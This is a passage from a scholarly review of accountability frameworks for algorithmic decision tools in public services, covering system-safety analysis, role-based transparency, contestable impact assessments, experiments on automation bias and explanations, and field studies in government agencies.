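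Researchers have since used ADMAPS outside that agency. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) is also about child welfare, but *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) applies the three elements to two official documents about the software that Canada uses to sort visa applications. For human discretion, it picks out a statement that visa officers will not know the sorting rules or see the system's analysis, which insulates their judgement from the software. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) uses the framework to read Canada's federal register of AI systems. The three elements evidently work as headings for sorting documents in another field, but this is a limited test because an official statement about discretion is poor evidence of how officers exercise it.

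### Control and feedback

System safety is a branch of engineering developed for aircraft and other dangerous technology. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adapts the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. She argues that accidents often happen even when every component works as designed. System safety engineers look for hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. They also examine each controller, which is any person or device that directs a process. A controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a way of observing the results and an adequate model of the process.

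A recruiter who works from the tool's ranking meets these conditions only in part. Her goal is to choose fairly against the profile. She can act by overruling the ranking, although accepting it takes less effort. She can observe only a score for each question, with no sign of who gave it, so her model of the process may be wrong. She has reason to think that a program scored each answer separately, but the human evaluators let earlier answers influence how they judge later ones. If the municipality introduces a cut-off, she also loses the ability to overrule the ranking for anyone below it.

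Leveson's method for a full analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Applied to the cut-off, they might run as follows:

1. *Identify the losses.* A suitable candidate loses the chance of a job because of a wrong score.
2. *Draw the control structure.* Arrows pointing down show control: the municipality and the provider set the template, which governs the chat. Arrows pointing up show feedback, such as scores and complaints.
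3. *Find the unsafe control actions, including failures to act.* The municipality keeps using a question that many good candidates misunderstand.
4. *Build loss scenarios.* A candidate who writes the language poorly gives short answers and falls below the cut-off. No recruiter reads them, so nobody reports the question, and the next vacancy uses it again.

The fourth step shows that the municipality will hear about people it should not have hired but has no regular way of finding out whom it wrongly rejected. An assessor could check every existing record without noticing this gap, because nobody collects the missing information.

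Dobbe also stresses that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to save money. A municipality might begin by using the system only for intake, start using the ranking in the meeting when staff are busy, and later drop the meeting for temporary posts. Each change could seem minor, and none would require new software, but an assessment made before adoption would no longer describe how the system was used. Someone could detect this drift by tracking how often the meeting's decisions differ from the ranking. The other frameworks can accommodate repeated reviews, but the expectation that risk will increase is part of system safety theory.

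Leveson argues that blame is the enemy of safety because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. This is in tension with Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that the actor may face consequences. Dobbe's answer is a "just culture", in which an organisation decides in advance who will judge risky acts and how, keeps these judgements separate from performance reviews, and allows appeals. This would probably encourage a recruiter to report her own errors. It does less for the candidate, who wants someone to be obliged to correct the error. The two aims are compatible if the consequences fall mainly on the organisation, but a municipality would have to design the arrangement that way.

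The effort an analysis takes varies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that a company start with one or two people and one type of threat, and estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. For one of the case studies in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), on text-to-image models, the lead author conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The analysts also had to decide what counted as a loss and where the system ended, so two competent teams could produce different maps of the same tool.

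STPA has a long record in other industries. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to the recruitment case, an analysis of a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare. Six people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups annotated maps of the system in two three-hour workshops, and the researchers did the rest of the analysis. They noticed that the municipality kept no error figures for the program. If it also dealt with complaints one at a time, a repeated fault could go unnoticed.

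The ombudsman staff contributed least to the maps. One of them objected that their work was "more about the human interest" and required a completely different way of thinking. The objection is fair, since the diagram shows a family's lost income only as an arrow. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which favours the method, accepts that such a model represents only part of a system. Dobbe co-authored the Dutch study, so it is not an independent test, and its loss scenarios are possible failures that the researchers worked out, not failures they observed.

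### Who can settle which question

Brännström and colleagues formalize the idea that transparency depends on the audience. They define each audience by its role, such as candidate, recruiter or appeals assessor, and derive the questions people in that role have from their rights and duties. The system is transparent to a role if people in that role can answer all of those questions.

The account begins with a network, *N*. It consists of sites, where information sits, and channels, which turn the information at some sites into information at others. A candidate's answers are a site, her score is another, and scoring is the channel between them. Information flows in one direction only. A role, *R*, has three parts:

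*R* = (*Q<sub>R</sub>*, *S<sub>R</sub>*, *V<sub>R</sub>*)

*Q<sub>R</sub>* is the set of legitimate questions of a person in role *R*. *S<sub>R</sub>* is the part of the network whose design that person knows, for example from a manual. *V<sub>R</sub>* is the part where that person can read the actual values in a particular case, for example from a log.

A question, *q*, is a set of alternatives, {*A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A<sub>k</sub>*}, one for each possible answer. Let *K<sub>R</sub>* be everything that could still be true given what the role can reach. For questions about the design, this depends on *S<sub>R</sub>*, and for questions about a particular case on *V<sub>R</sub>*. The role can settle the question if

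*K<sub>R</sub>* ⊆ *A<sub>i</sub>* for exactly one *i*.

The information available to someone in the role must rule out every answer except one. Brännström and colleagues add a rule against jumping to conclusions. If one route from the answers to the score is visible and another is hidden, someone in the role may not assume that the visible one produced the score.

The candidate's question "Was I hired, and if not, where did I drop out?" has one alternative for being hired and one for each step at which the process removes people. If the municipality tells her she dropped out at the ranking, every remaining possibility lies within a single alternative. That settles her question without her seeing the model, the template or anyone else's score.

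Now suppose she asks "Who or what scored my answers, and who or what then turned me down?" Either a program (*p*) or a human evaluator (*h*) scored them, and either a cut-off (*c*) or a meeting (*m*) removed her. That gives four alternatives:

*q* = {*pc*, *pm*, *hc*, *hm*}

Suppose the municipality uses a cut-off for some vacancies and a meeting for others, and does not tell the provider which. The provider's log shows that a program did the scoring, which leaves {*pc*, *pm*}. The municipality's file shows a cut-off, which leaves {*pc*, *hc*}. Only *pc* is in both sets, so the provider and the municipality can identify what happened by combining their records, but neither can do so alone. The candidate knows her total and that she was unsuccessful, and cannot rule out any of the four possibilities.

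The question is easy to get wrong. Even Brännström and colleagues write that candidates below the cut-off are rejected without being seen by a human assessor, but according to their diagram, the provider's evaluators may have scored some of them.

Hiding whether a program or a person scored the answers matters most in an appeal. Suppose a candidate answers two questions rudely and the next sixteen well, but gets low scores throughout. An appeals assessor who knows that the program scores each answer separately will see that something is wrong. A human evaluator might have let the rudeness lower the later scores, but the assessor cannot check this because nothing she has access to shows who did the scoring.

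Brännström and colleagues went through 24 questions for five roles in this way. Some of their verdicts are as follows:

| Role and question | No tool, or intake only | Ranking for the meeting | Automatic cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: Was I hired, and where did I drop out? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recruiter: Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Partly | Partly above the cut-off, no below it |
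| HR manager: Which steps touch personal data, and can we trace it? | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals assessor: What did the decision rest on? | Yes, with another role's help | Partly | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: Did staff follow the procedure? | No | Partly | Partly |

The same software can prevent a question from being answered in one arrangement but not in another, so an assessment of the software alone could not have produced the table. The last row shows that automation does not always make a process more opaque. It improves with the tool, probably because the tool stores answers and scores, whereas the old process left only rough grades and personal notes.

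Many of the poor verdicts came from the unrecorded meetings and the undisclosed evaluators. After the assessment, the municipality began logging informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates its human evaluators had scored. The framework's particular advantage is that it can locate information that exists but does not reach the person who needs it, and show that one change would help several people.

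It does not show whether that person would understand the answer. It also cannot generate the list of legitimate questions, and Brännström and colleagues found that many organisations struggle to say what they owe to whom. Drawing the network requires interviews with both parties to the contract and someone trained in the notation, so a provider could stop the exercise by refusing to cooperate. Both organisations in this study were unusually willing. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers gave the verdicts themselves, on a tool that the municipality was not yet using, and nobody has checked whether real recruiters and candidates can answer the questions marked "yes".

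### Who may contest the assessment

A candidate who finds out how a municipality rejected her may still be unable to do anything about it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, start from Bovens's account of accountability, in which an actor answers to a forum, and add the public as a third party to which the forum must answer. They argue that someone outside needs the power to object because a regulator usually depends on developers to define and measure the harms of their own systems, and over time comes to share the developers' priorities.

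Their model is the environmental impact assessment in the United States. Under a 1969 law, a developer that wants to build certain kinds of projects must document the expected effects, and a government agency decides whether to accept the document. If the agency accepts it, opponents can sue the agency, arguing that the assessment left out an effect, used a poor method, or should have led the agency to recommend a less harmful design.

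Suing the company directly is much harder, because American federal courts require a harm that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. Rejected applicants often cannot show such a harm, because they may not know that software was involved and can learn little about how it works from a single rejection. German journalists tested a system for scoring video interviews by comparing versions of the same video, and found that adding a bookcase to the background changed a candidate's personality scores. An ordinary applicant has no opportunity to make that comparison.

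An assessor applying the framework to the municipality would ask who wrote the assessment, who accepted it, and who could read and challenge it. The municipality commissioned the assessment of a tool it was considering using, and an auditing firm carried out the work for a fee. The paper discloses that Brännström co-owns the firm, which received no payment for the academic research. The researchers list interviews with recruiters, managers, technical staff and the provider, but none with candidates. The candidates' questions in the table are therefore the researchers' view of what candidates need to know.

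None of this makes the findings wrong, and the two repairs will probably help candidates. But suppose the assessment had overlooked people who write the language poorly. Brännström and colleagues describe no procedure by which those people, or a trade union, could have read it and objected. The appeals assessor hears complaints about individual decisions, not about the decision to adopt the tool. Metcalf and colleagues would want the public to see at least the tool's purpose and limits, the features it uses, the criteria for fairness, and enough information to compare the provider's claims with the results. Their approach would also give affected people a right to take part. The other frameworks can include affected people, as the Dutch workshops included their representatives, but only if whoever runs the exercise invites them.

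That right also makes the framework hard to set up and use. An organisation can invite comments, but only a legislature can require an agency to review assessments and give the public a way into court. Objectors then need lawyers and experts. American judges in environmental cases often decide whether the agency followed the proper procedure, not whether its conclusion was sound, so a bad tool might survive a challenge if it was thoroughly documented. The evidence that such a regime can work comes from environmental law, where lawsuits and public pressure led the US government to order agencies to consider whether pollution fell mainly on disadvantaged communities. Metcalf and colleagues offer no comparable evidence for algorithms, and their account of access to the courts is mainly American, so it would need reworking for a municipality under European law.

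## Experiments on explanations and human oversight

Under two of the three arrangements the municipality compared, a recruiter and a hiring manager would still meet to choose a shortlist, and part of their job would be to catch the tool's mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of this kind for high-risk systems. This requirement rests on the assumption that a person who sees a system's output, perhaps with an explanation, will notice when it is wrong and can then answer for the decision. Experiments can test the first part of that assumption, that the person will notice errors.

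The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting kinds of error, acting on bad advice (errors of commission) and missing a problem because the system did not flag it (errors of omission). *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives an example of the first kind, a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

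It is less clear how common the bias is at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, so these studies may have measured indifference as much as trust in machines. Two larger experiments avoid this problem by using professionals, but their results differ.

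### A tool that came with a warning

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The study's applicants were 528 members of the public. For the hiring half, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending half, they received a loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

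Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, alone or with one of the two tools, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had actually performed. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and a smaller grade for each characteristic. A person using the generic tool might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers also told these participants that relying on the tool could lead them to discriminate, a plain warning that few overseers in a real office would get.

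The professionals followed the generic tool as often as the fair one, though they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. This weak influence was still enough to change the results for gender. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women. With the fair tool they showed no gender preference, and with the generic tool they discriminated against women. Italians and Germans each said they preferred their compatriots. The fair tool did not reduce the nationality bias in their choices, and the generic tool led to discrimination against Italians.

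Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences. This is true but incomplete, because those preferences influenced choices about equally with the fair tool, the generic tool and no tool. The tools also influenced choices, but they did not change the professionals' existing bias.

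Most participants would have earned more by always following their tool, whichever one they had, so a banker who rejected the generic tool's advice to be fair could expect to lose money. The experiment shows that a warning and a full explanation did not stop discrimination under those conditions, but it does not show whether participants failed to notice the problem or noticed it and followed the tool for the money.

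The follow-up interviews suggest that the professionals face the same conflict in their real jobs. Thirteen of them volunteered for interviews and small workshops, so they may not be typical. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never found out whether their own choices or the tool's had turned out well. A recruiter who follows company policy against her own sense of fairness can only say whose policy it was, and someone more senior would have to justify it. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, which would at least address the complaint about feedback.

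### A score that nobody copied

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a risk-scoring tool on real child-welfare cases in one of Colorado's largest counties. When social workers there receive a report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, they have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and they send one for about 30 per cent of reports. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child to foster care within two years. If one child was later removed and another was not, the tool gave the removed child the higher score about 76 per cent of the time.

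The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomised by household whether the workers could see the score. A team of about five first heard the new allegation read aloud. One of them, usually the supervisor, then looked up the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed. The tool was optional, but according to the teams' notes, they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

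Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by the children's later hospital records, which the agency could not influence. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This result alone is only suggestive, because chance would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100 if the score had no effect (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. All six were lower in that group, but the trial detected no change in foster care removals or repeat reports. Overall, the evidence of a benefit is fairly good, but weaker than the 21 per cent figure alone might suggest.

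When the score was available, workers investigated different families, but not more families overall or more of those with high scores. Children whom the teams decided not to visit came to less harm afterwards when a score was available, which means the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. When the teams did send an investigator, they found an injury in about 11 per cent of cases with the score, compared with 6 per cent without it.

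Teams that saw a score wrote more often in their notes about custody, siblings, and what was new in the family's situation, which may help explain the result. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a long history, leaving them more time to consider what the new allegation meant in light of that history. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty. The researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted the same discussion.

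They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated only the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favour the software, this rule would have done no better than workers who had the score, and it would have sent investigators to many more Hispanic and low-income families. They could only estimate this because state law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score, so they could not test the software alone.

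### What might explain the contrast

The two studies differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other.

| | Hiring and lending experiment | Child protection trial |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew that the tool did not | At most, the applicant's gender and nationality | The new allegation, and details from past investigations |
| Explanation | A grade for every characteristic | None for the individual score, though workers knew the inputs |
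| Preparation | A description of the tool | Training with examples of why not to rely on the score alone |
| Who decided | One person, online | About five colleagues, who had to agree |
| What was at stake | A few euros | A child's safety |
| What the researchers measured | Reliance and discrimination | Hospital visits and investigations |

The first row is probably the most important. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models only information that the professionals could also see, so a professional who disagreed with the tool could do little except weigh the same facts differently. The social workers also knew the current allegations, which the county had deliberately left out of the model, partly to remind them that their own judgement was necessary. Their training included the example of a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The child's score would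 be low, but state law requires an investigation.

Better explanations are probably not the reason, since the professionals in Italy and Germany had a detailed explanation and the social workers had none. The effect of working in a team is harder to assess. Larger teams in Colorado made more equitable decisions on some measures, but the county did not assign team sizes at random, and the trial could not distinguish their effects on children's health. To separate these influences, researchers would have to vary them one at a time with the same tool.

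The Colorado trial also provides little evidence about how workers would have treated a strongly biased tool. The model did not use race. In the group without scores, workers investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other children with similar risk, and this gap largely closed when workers could see the scores. The result is encouraging, but the sample included only 170 Black children.

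### Paying, hurrying and questioning the overseer

Catching a mistake takes effort. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when each correction meant extra work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that deferring to a worse adviser can therefore be rational. Suppose that a person is right with probability *P*<sub>H</sub> and the AI with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub>. A correct decision earns *γ*, a wrong one costs *β*, and working the problem out costs effort worth *λ*. The person does better by accepting the AI's answer whenever

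*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

If a correct answer earns 6, a wrong one loses 4 and the effort subtracts 1, the last term is 0.1. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 75 per cent of the time. This choice involves no confusion or misplaced trust. On this model, people rely less on a less accurate AI when the stakes are higher, and more when their caseload is heavy.

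Holstein and colleagues tested whether bonuses for answering without an AI's help would make people rely on it less. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify 30 distorted photographs, with an AI available to help. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for getting the answer by themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for getting the answer by themselves on photographs where the AI was unsure. People simply accepted the AI's answer on 51 per cent of photographs in the first group, 13 per cent with the flat bonus and 20 per cent with the targeted one.

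Accuracy hardly improved, at 64.3 per cent in the first group, 63.2 with the flat bonus and 65.3 with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance in an ordinary comparison between groups of 60. Some people gamed the flat bonus by clicking "solve" and then entering the AI's answer. Recruiters could do much the same if their employer counted how often they departed from a ranking.

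Other experiments with financial incentives are no more encouraging. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. This matters because an unsure overseer should pass the case to someone else. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine. The workers gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. When a mistake cost them 80 cents, they took 40 per cent longer over the first answer but were barely more accurate.

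A time limit did more harm. Workers who had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus rushed even though they never reached the limit, taking 20 seconds on average. They relied on the advice less wisely and made slightly more mistakes. One said they "just went with" the AI's decision in the timed cases. The wider evidence is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

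Changing the order of work costs less than changing pay. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Colorado's routine was partly similar, since the teams heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score.

Another change, suggested by accountability in Bovens's sense, is to tell people in advance that they will have to justify their decisions. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat had found in an experiment in the Netherlands that people adopted an algorithm's advice selectively when it matched their stereotypes. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, they designed a follow-up that gives the warning to some participants at random. They expect the warning to help, based on research in social psychology, and the International AI Safety Report likewise concludes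 that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability.

The effect of a duty to justify decisions may depend on whether the person can pass the responsibility on. In a sales forecasting experiment, Aschauer found that experienced managers used advice to improve their accuracy when they could not share responsibility with the adviser. When they could, they used the advice to share responsibility instead. They preferred to share it with a human, who can take the blame, unless they saw the algorithm as socially competent. If that holds elsewhere, a duty to justify decisions would work less well where "the system recommended it" counts as a justification. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment that runs until December 2027, should provide more direct evidence because it varies how far people are accountable for an AI tool's errors.

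### What explanations do

*Trusting the Tool* concludes from earlier experiments that an explanation is most useful to an overseer when it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Some of those experiments found that explanations increase over-reliance when they don't do this. If software rejects an applicant for lacking a driving licence, for example, a recruiter can look for the licence. But someone shown a list of the words that made a hotel review seem fake has nothing similar to look up.

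Haduong and Smith tested two kinds of explanation, highlighted words and short paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote to justify the AI's answer. Only the paragraphs raised accuracy, although ChatGPT had no information about how the classifier worked and could have defended the opposite answer just as fluently. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made simulated parole decisions. They decided more fairly when they saw explanations of how biased the AI's advice was, even though the researchers had generated those explanations at random. Perhaps the explanations simply reminded people to think about fairness.

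So an explanation can improve a decision without accurately describing how the model works. That may be good enough for a designer who wants better decisions, but it is a serious defect when someone has to account for what the system did. An overseer who relies on such an explanation to tell a tribunal why the system scored somebody low will give a false reason.

People affected by automated decisions face the opposite risk, that an explanation will reassure them when it shouldn't. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews earlier studies that found explanations make automated decisions seem fairer. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) gave people different amounts of explanation of an unfair model. The share who rated the model as fair was highest in the two groups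 that received the most explanation. The experiment was small, with just over 80 participants, but it is a good reason not to treat satisfaction with an explanation as a sign that the explanation has worked.

Most of this research collects people's opinions of explanations. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), for instance, people read about Jane, who asks her bank's chatbot why she was refused a loan, and then evaluate the kind of answer she gets. To test contestability, researchers would put a mistake in Jane's file and measure whether the answer helped her find it and get the decision changed. None of the experiments described here did that, so for now the claim that explanations help people contest decisions rests on argument.

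The argument is mostly against the usual methods of explanation. A popular one is the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the result, such as "you would have received the loan if you had paid off your credit card." This is useful to someone who accepts the decision and wants to qualify next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) points out that a person who contests a decision thinks instead that the bank is wrong about her and that the decision should change to fit the facts. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that explanations may miss what made the difference. This is a particular risk when a person, such as a recruiter, decides after seeing a model's score, because a counterfactual for the model does not show what the recruiter would have done.

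*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a hypothetical applicant whom a bank rejects for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". To challenge the decision, she would have to check the data, see whether different data changed the result, and compare herself with similar applicants. The paper proposes a right to submit altered versions of one's own case and see the results, without access to the model's internals. The German journalists who put a bookcase behind a job candidate ran this kind of test on their own initiative. An experiment could easily try the proposal by giving some applicants the explanation and others the chance to test their own case.

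### Habit

Grimon and Mills randomised the families, so they can attribute the difference in hospital visits to the score rather than to the kind of worker who likes using scores. In most of the other experiments, each participant sat at a screen for a single session, without colleagues or a manager.

A single session also misses whatever happens as people get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. People may come to trust the tool too much, stop paying attention to its alerts, or gradually learn when to believe it. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that doctors make the right decision in the following share of cases:

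| Doctors' experience with the tool | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Have it today for the first time | 80% |
| Have had it for six months and still do | 74% |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 65% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, here 10 points. The *habituation effect* is the change from first use to long use, here a loss of 6 points. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, a gain of 4 points, which is what a hospital would eventually get from the tool. The *skilling effect* is the difference between doctors who have just lost the tool and those who never had it. Here it is a loss of 5 points, which suggests that the doctors have become worse at working alone. A one-day experiment would measure only the immediate effect. To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and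 introducing or withdrawing it at different times for the rest.

The experiment with 12 pairs of applicants could measure little beyond the immediate effect. The Colorado trial lasted long enough for habits to form, but it has a weakness that Wang and Baiocchi identify in designs that randomise cases instead of decision-makers. The same workers handled families with and without scores, so experience with the tool could have changed how they treated the comparison group. Grimon and Mills found similar benefits in the first three quarters of the trial. They found none in the last quarter, which left little time to observe hospital visits, and the estimates for each quarter are imprecise. They note that if workers applied what they learned from the tool to every family, the trial would understate its benefit. If workers lost some of their skill at judging families without a score, the comparison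 group would have fared worse than it would have before the tool arrived, and the trial would overstate the benefit.

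## Field studies and surveys inside organisations

Habits take months to form, and people pick up many of them from colleagues, so researchers usually have to spend time in the workplace to observe them. Fieldwork also includes people the experiments leave out, such as the analyst who decides how much to tell users about a model, or the manager who assumes another department is writing the documentation. If a court or regulator later asks the organisation to explain itself, its answer will depend on what these people wrote down.

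### What public servants said in 2016

*Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) reports on interviews with 27 people in five countries, mostly public servants and contractors who built or managed machine-learning systems. The systems' uses included detecting tax fraud, directing police patrols and allocating courses to prisoners. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) gives a fuller analysis of the same interviews. Public bodies commonly forbid recording such conversations, so the interviewer took notes and typed them up the same day.

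Much of the transparency these people described was for colleagues rather than the public. Staff at two tax agencies could build neural networks but often chose simpler models, because the departments that would use the models wanted to know how they worked. For a similar reason, a contractor cut a police model of knife-crime risk from 18,000 variables to eight, after agreeing with the police to aim for about 75 per cent accuracy.

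One of the tax agencies also withheld information from its own auditors. It told them what the model predicted and which kinds of business it covered, but not the risk factors for a particular business, in case they looked for those factors instead of following the model's output. The auditors' findings would become data for later models, so auditors who second-guessed the model could distort those later versions. Veale calls this "internal gaming", and notes that most people who worried about gaming were anticipating it rather than describing cases they had seen.

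A police modeller had the opposite problem, because information did not reach the people building the model. After a tip-off, officers looked for human trafficking at car washes. The force had almost no other reports of trafficking, so the model began to predict it only at car washes, which the modeller found hard to explain to superiors. Even with full access to the model, an outsider could not have explained the high scores for car washes without knowing about the tip-off.

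Veale's interviewees did not complain about trade secrets, and public bodies had often built their systems themselves or kept the rights to what consultants built for them. In later fieldwork, from 2025, British councils described much less control. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who says councils are "at the mercy of vendors to an extent" when they ask for changes to a product.

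Police officers also appear less willing to use such tools. A former head of predictive policing told Veale that motorcycle officers enjoyed working through a list of likely targets, but helicopter pilots resented being told where to fly. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) summarises a later study of 40 people at Police Scotland, which found that officers were averse to predictive risk assessment and facial recognition, and worried that reliance on data was eroding community policing. The difference may partly be because Veale mostly interviewed people who built or ran the systems.

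### Nobody's job

*Improvising Accountability* (Gagua, 2025) describes a year and a half of fieldwork at a Dutch regulatory agency that was developing AI to help target its inspections. Gagua interviewed 15 people, including data scientists, inspectors and managers, and also attended five meetings and read internal documents. Gagua followed both an older inspection model and a newer algorithm that was still in development.

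The agency expected its staff to be transparent about these systems, but nobody had settled what this required or whose job it was. One manager said their team thought the legal department was handling the risk documentation, "but they assumed we had it". Teams therefore decided case by case what to disclose and who would be responsible for it. One team tried to build an explanation tool from SHAP values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered a model's output, but realised that most users did not understand them. Some staff used explanation tools mainly to demonstrate compliance, while others adapted them to the audience. Teams drafted their own guidelines and revised them as they went, and one participant said that "sometimes we just had to go with what felt right".

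Gagua thinks staff showed resilience and judgement by improvising when they had to make decisions before any formal process existed. This is fair to the staff, but a business that wants to challenge an inspection cannot appeal to a guideline that exists only in a team's working habits. Staff who choose their own standard are also not yet accountable to anyone in Bovens's sense. Gagua's preliminary findings show how staff decided what to explain, but not whether the explanations were useful to outsiders, and Gagua gives no example of what an inspected business learned or asked.

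A written policy does not necessarily solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 people about AI in British local government, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. National guidance had told civil servants never to put personal data into public chatbots, but participants said council staff were secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. One complained that the policy on responsible use was full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Others blamed excessive caution, saying that staff found their own tools when their employers were slow to approve a safe one.

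If a caseworker keeps their use of AI secret from the council, the child's parents cannot find out about it from the council, even though the council would have to account for it. The evidence is mostly second-hand, because participants were often describing what other people did. The researchers also found participants through their own contacts and referrals. The evidence is enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

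One participant described a social worker who used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. She read the summary and found that it said "something completely different". Without that check, the person concerned might have received the wrong care plan. Unlike many overseers in the experiments, the social worker could compare the output with a document she had in front of her. Interviews can reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed, however.

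Participants also described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI lack the authority or ability to do anything about it. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviews research on why organisations fail to act on their principles and finds four common barriers:

- *Perceived neutrality.* Developers regard a tool as neutral and what people do with it as somebody else's concern.
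- *Power to act.* Software engineers in one study could identify ethical problems without a checklist, but many did nothing because they feared for their income, their future jobs or their visas.
- *Many hands.* Developers who build one component acknowledge possible harms but consider them another person's job.
- *Organisational culture.* Developers at start-ups had ethical concerns but set them aside because they were only building a prototype, although early versions influence the final product.

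The Dutch manager's missing documentation is an example of the problem of many hands, while the councils' mismatch comes from having too little power to act. The gap between policy and practice is also older than AI. Ruster cites a study of the 1994 Fortune 1000, a list of large American companies, which found that most had adopted ethics policies or codes but varied greatly in how far they put them into practice.

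Ruster concludes that technical approaches are too narrow to overcome these barriers. This conclusion follows partly from classifying audits and impact assessments as technical, along with software for detecting bias. But an audit that a regulator can demand might give a worried engineer the power she lacks.

### A score that sets the rate of pay

The tax agency feared that its staff would game a model, and Saxena and colleagues found that caseworkers routinely did this at the Midwestern child-welfare agency where they tried out ADMAPS. One researcher sat in on 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. State law required caseworkers to use a scoring tool called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) when a child entered care and every six months afterwards. The tool was meant to describe the child's needs so that everyone working on the case could plan services. The state then began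 using the same scores to calculate foster parents' pay, which was higher for children with greater mental health needs.

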